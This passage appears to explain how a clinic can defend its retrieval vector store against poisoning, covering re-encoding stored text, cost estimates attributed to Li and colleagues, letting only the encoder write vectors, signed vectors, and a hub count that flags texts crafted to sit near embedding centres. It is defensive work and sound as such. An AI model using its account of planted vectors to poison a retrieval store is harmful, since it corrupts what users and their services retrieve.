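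Recomputing every vector in the store from its text removes any that don't match. Li and colleagues consider this too expensive to repeat often with a new encoder. They estimate that 138 million passages would take more than ten hours on eight high-end graphics cards, or cost $166 to $1,079 through OpenAI. But the original encoder is enough to replace planted vectors, and most stores are much smaller. At the lower of OpenAI's two prices, the clinic would pay about 60 cents for 100,000 passages of 300 tokens each.

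The clinic can prevent most of these mismatches by refusing vectors that others have computed. Its staff and applications would submit only text, and only the program that runs the encoder would have permission to write vectors. The clinic would keep the texts from a downloaded dataset and discard the vectors. Signed vectors give the same protection only if the signer computed them from the text. An attacker would then have to write a text that the encoder places near a centre, and the hub count can still find such a text.
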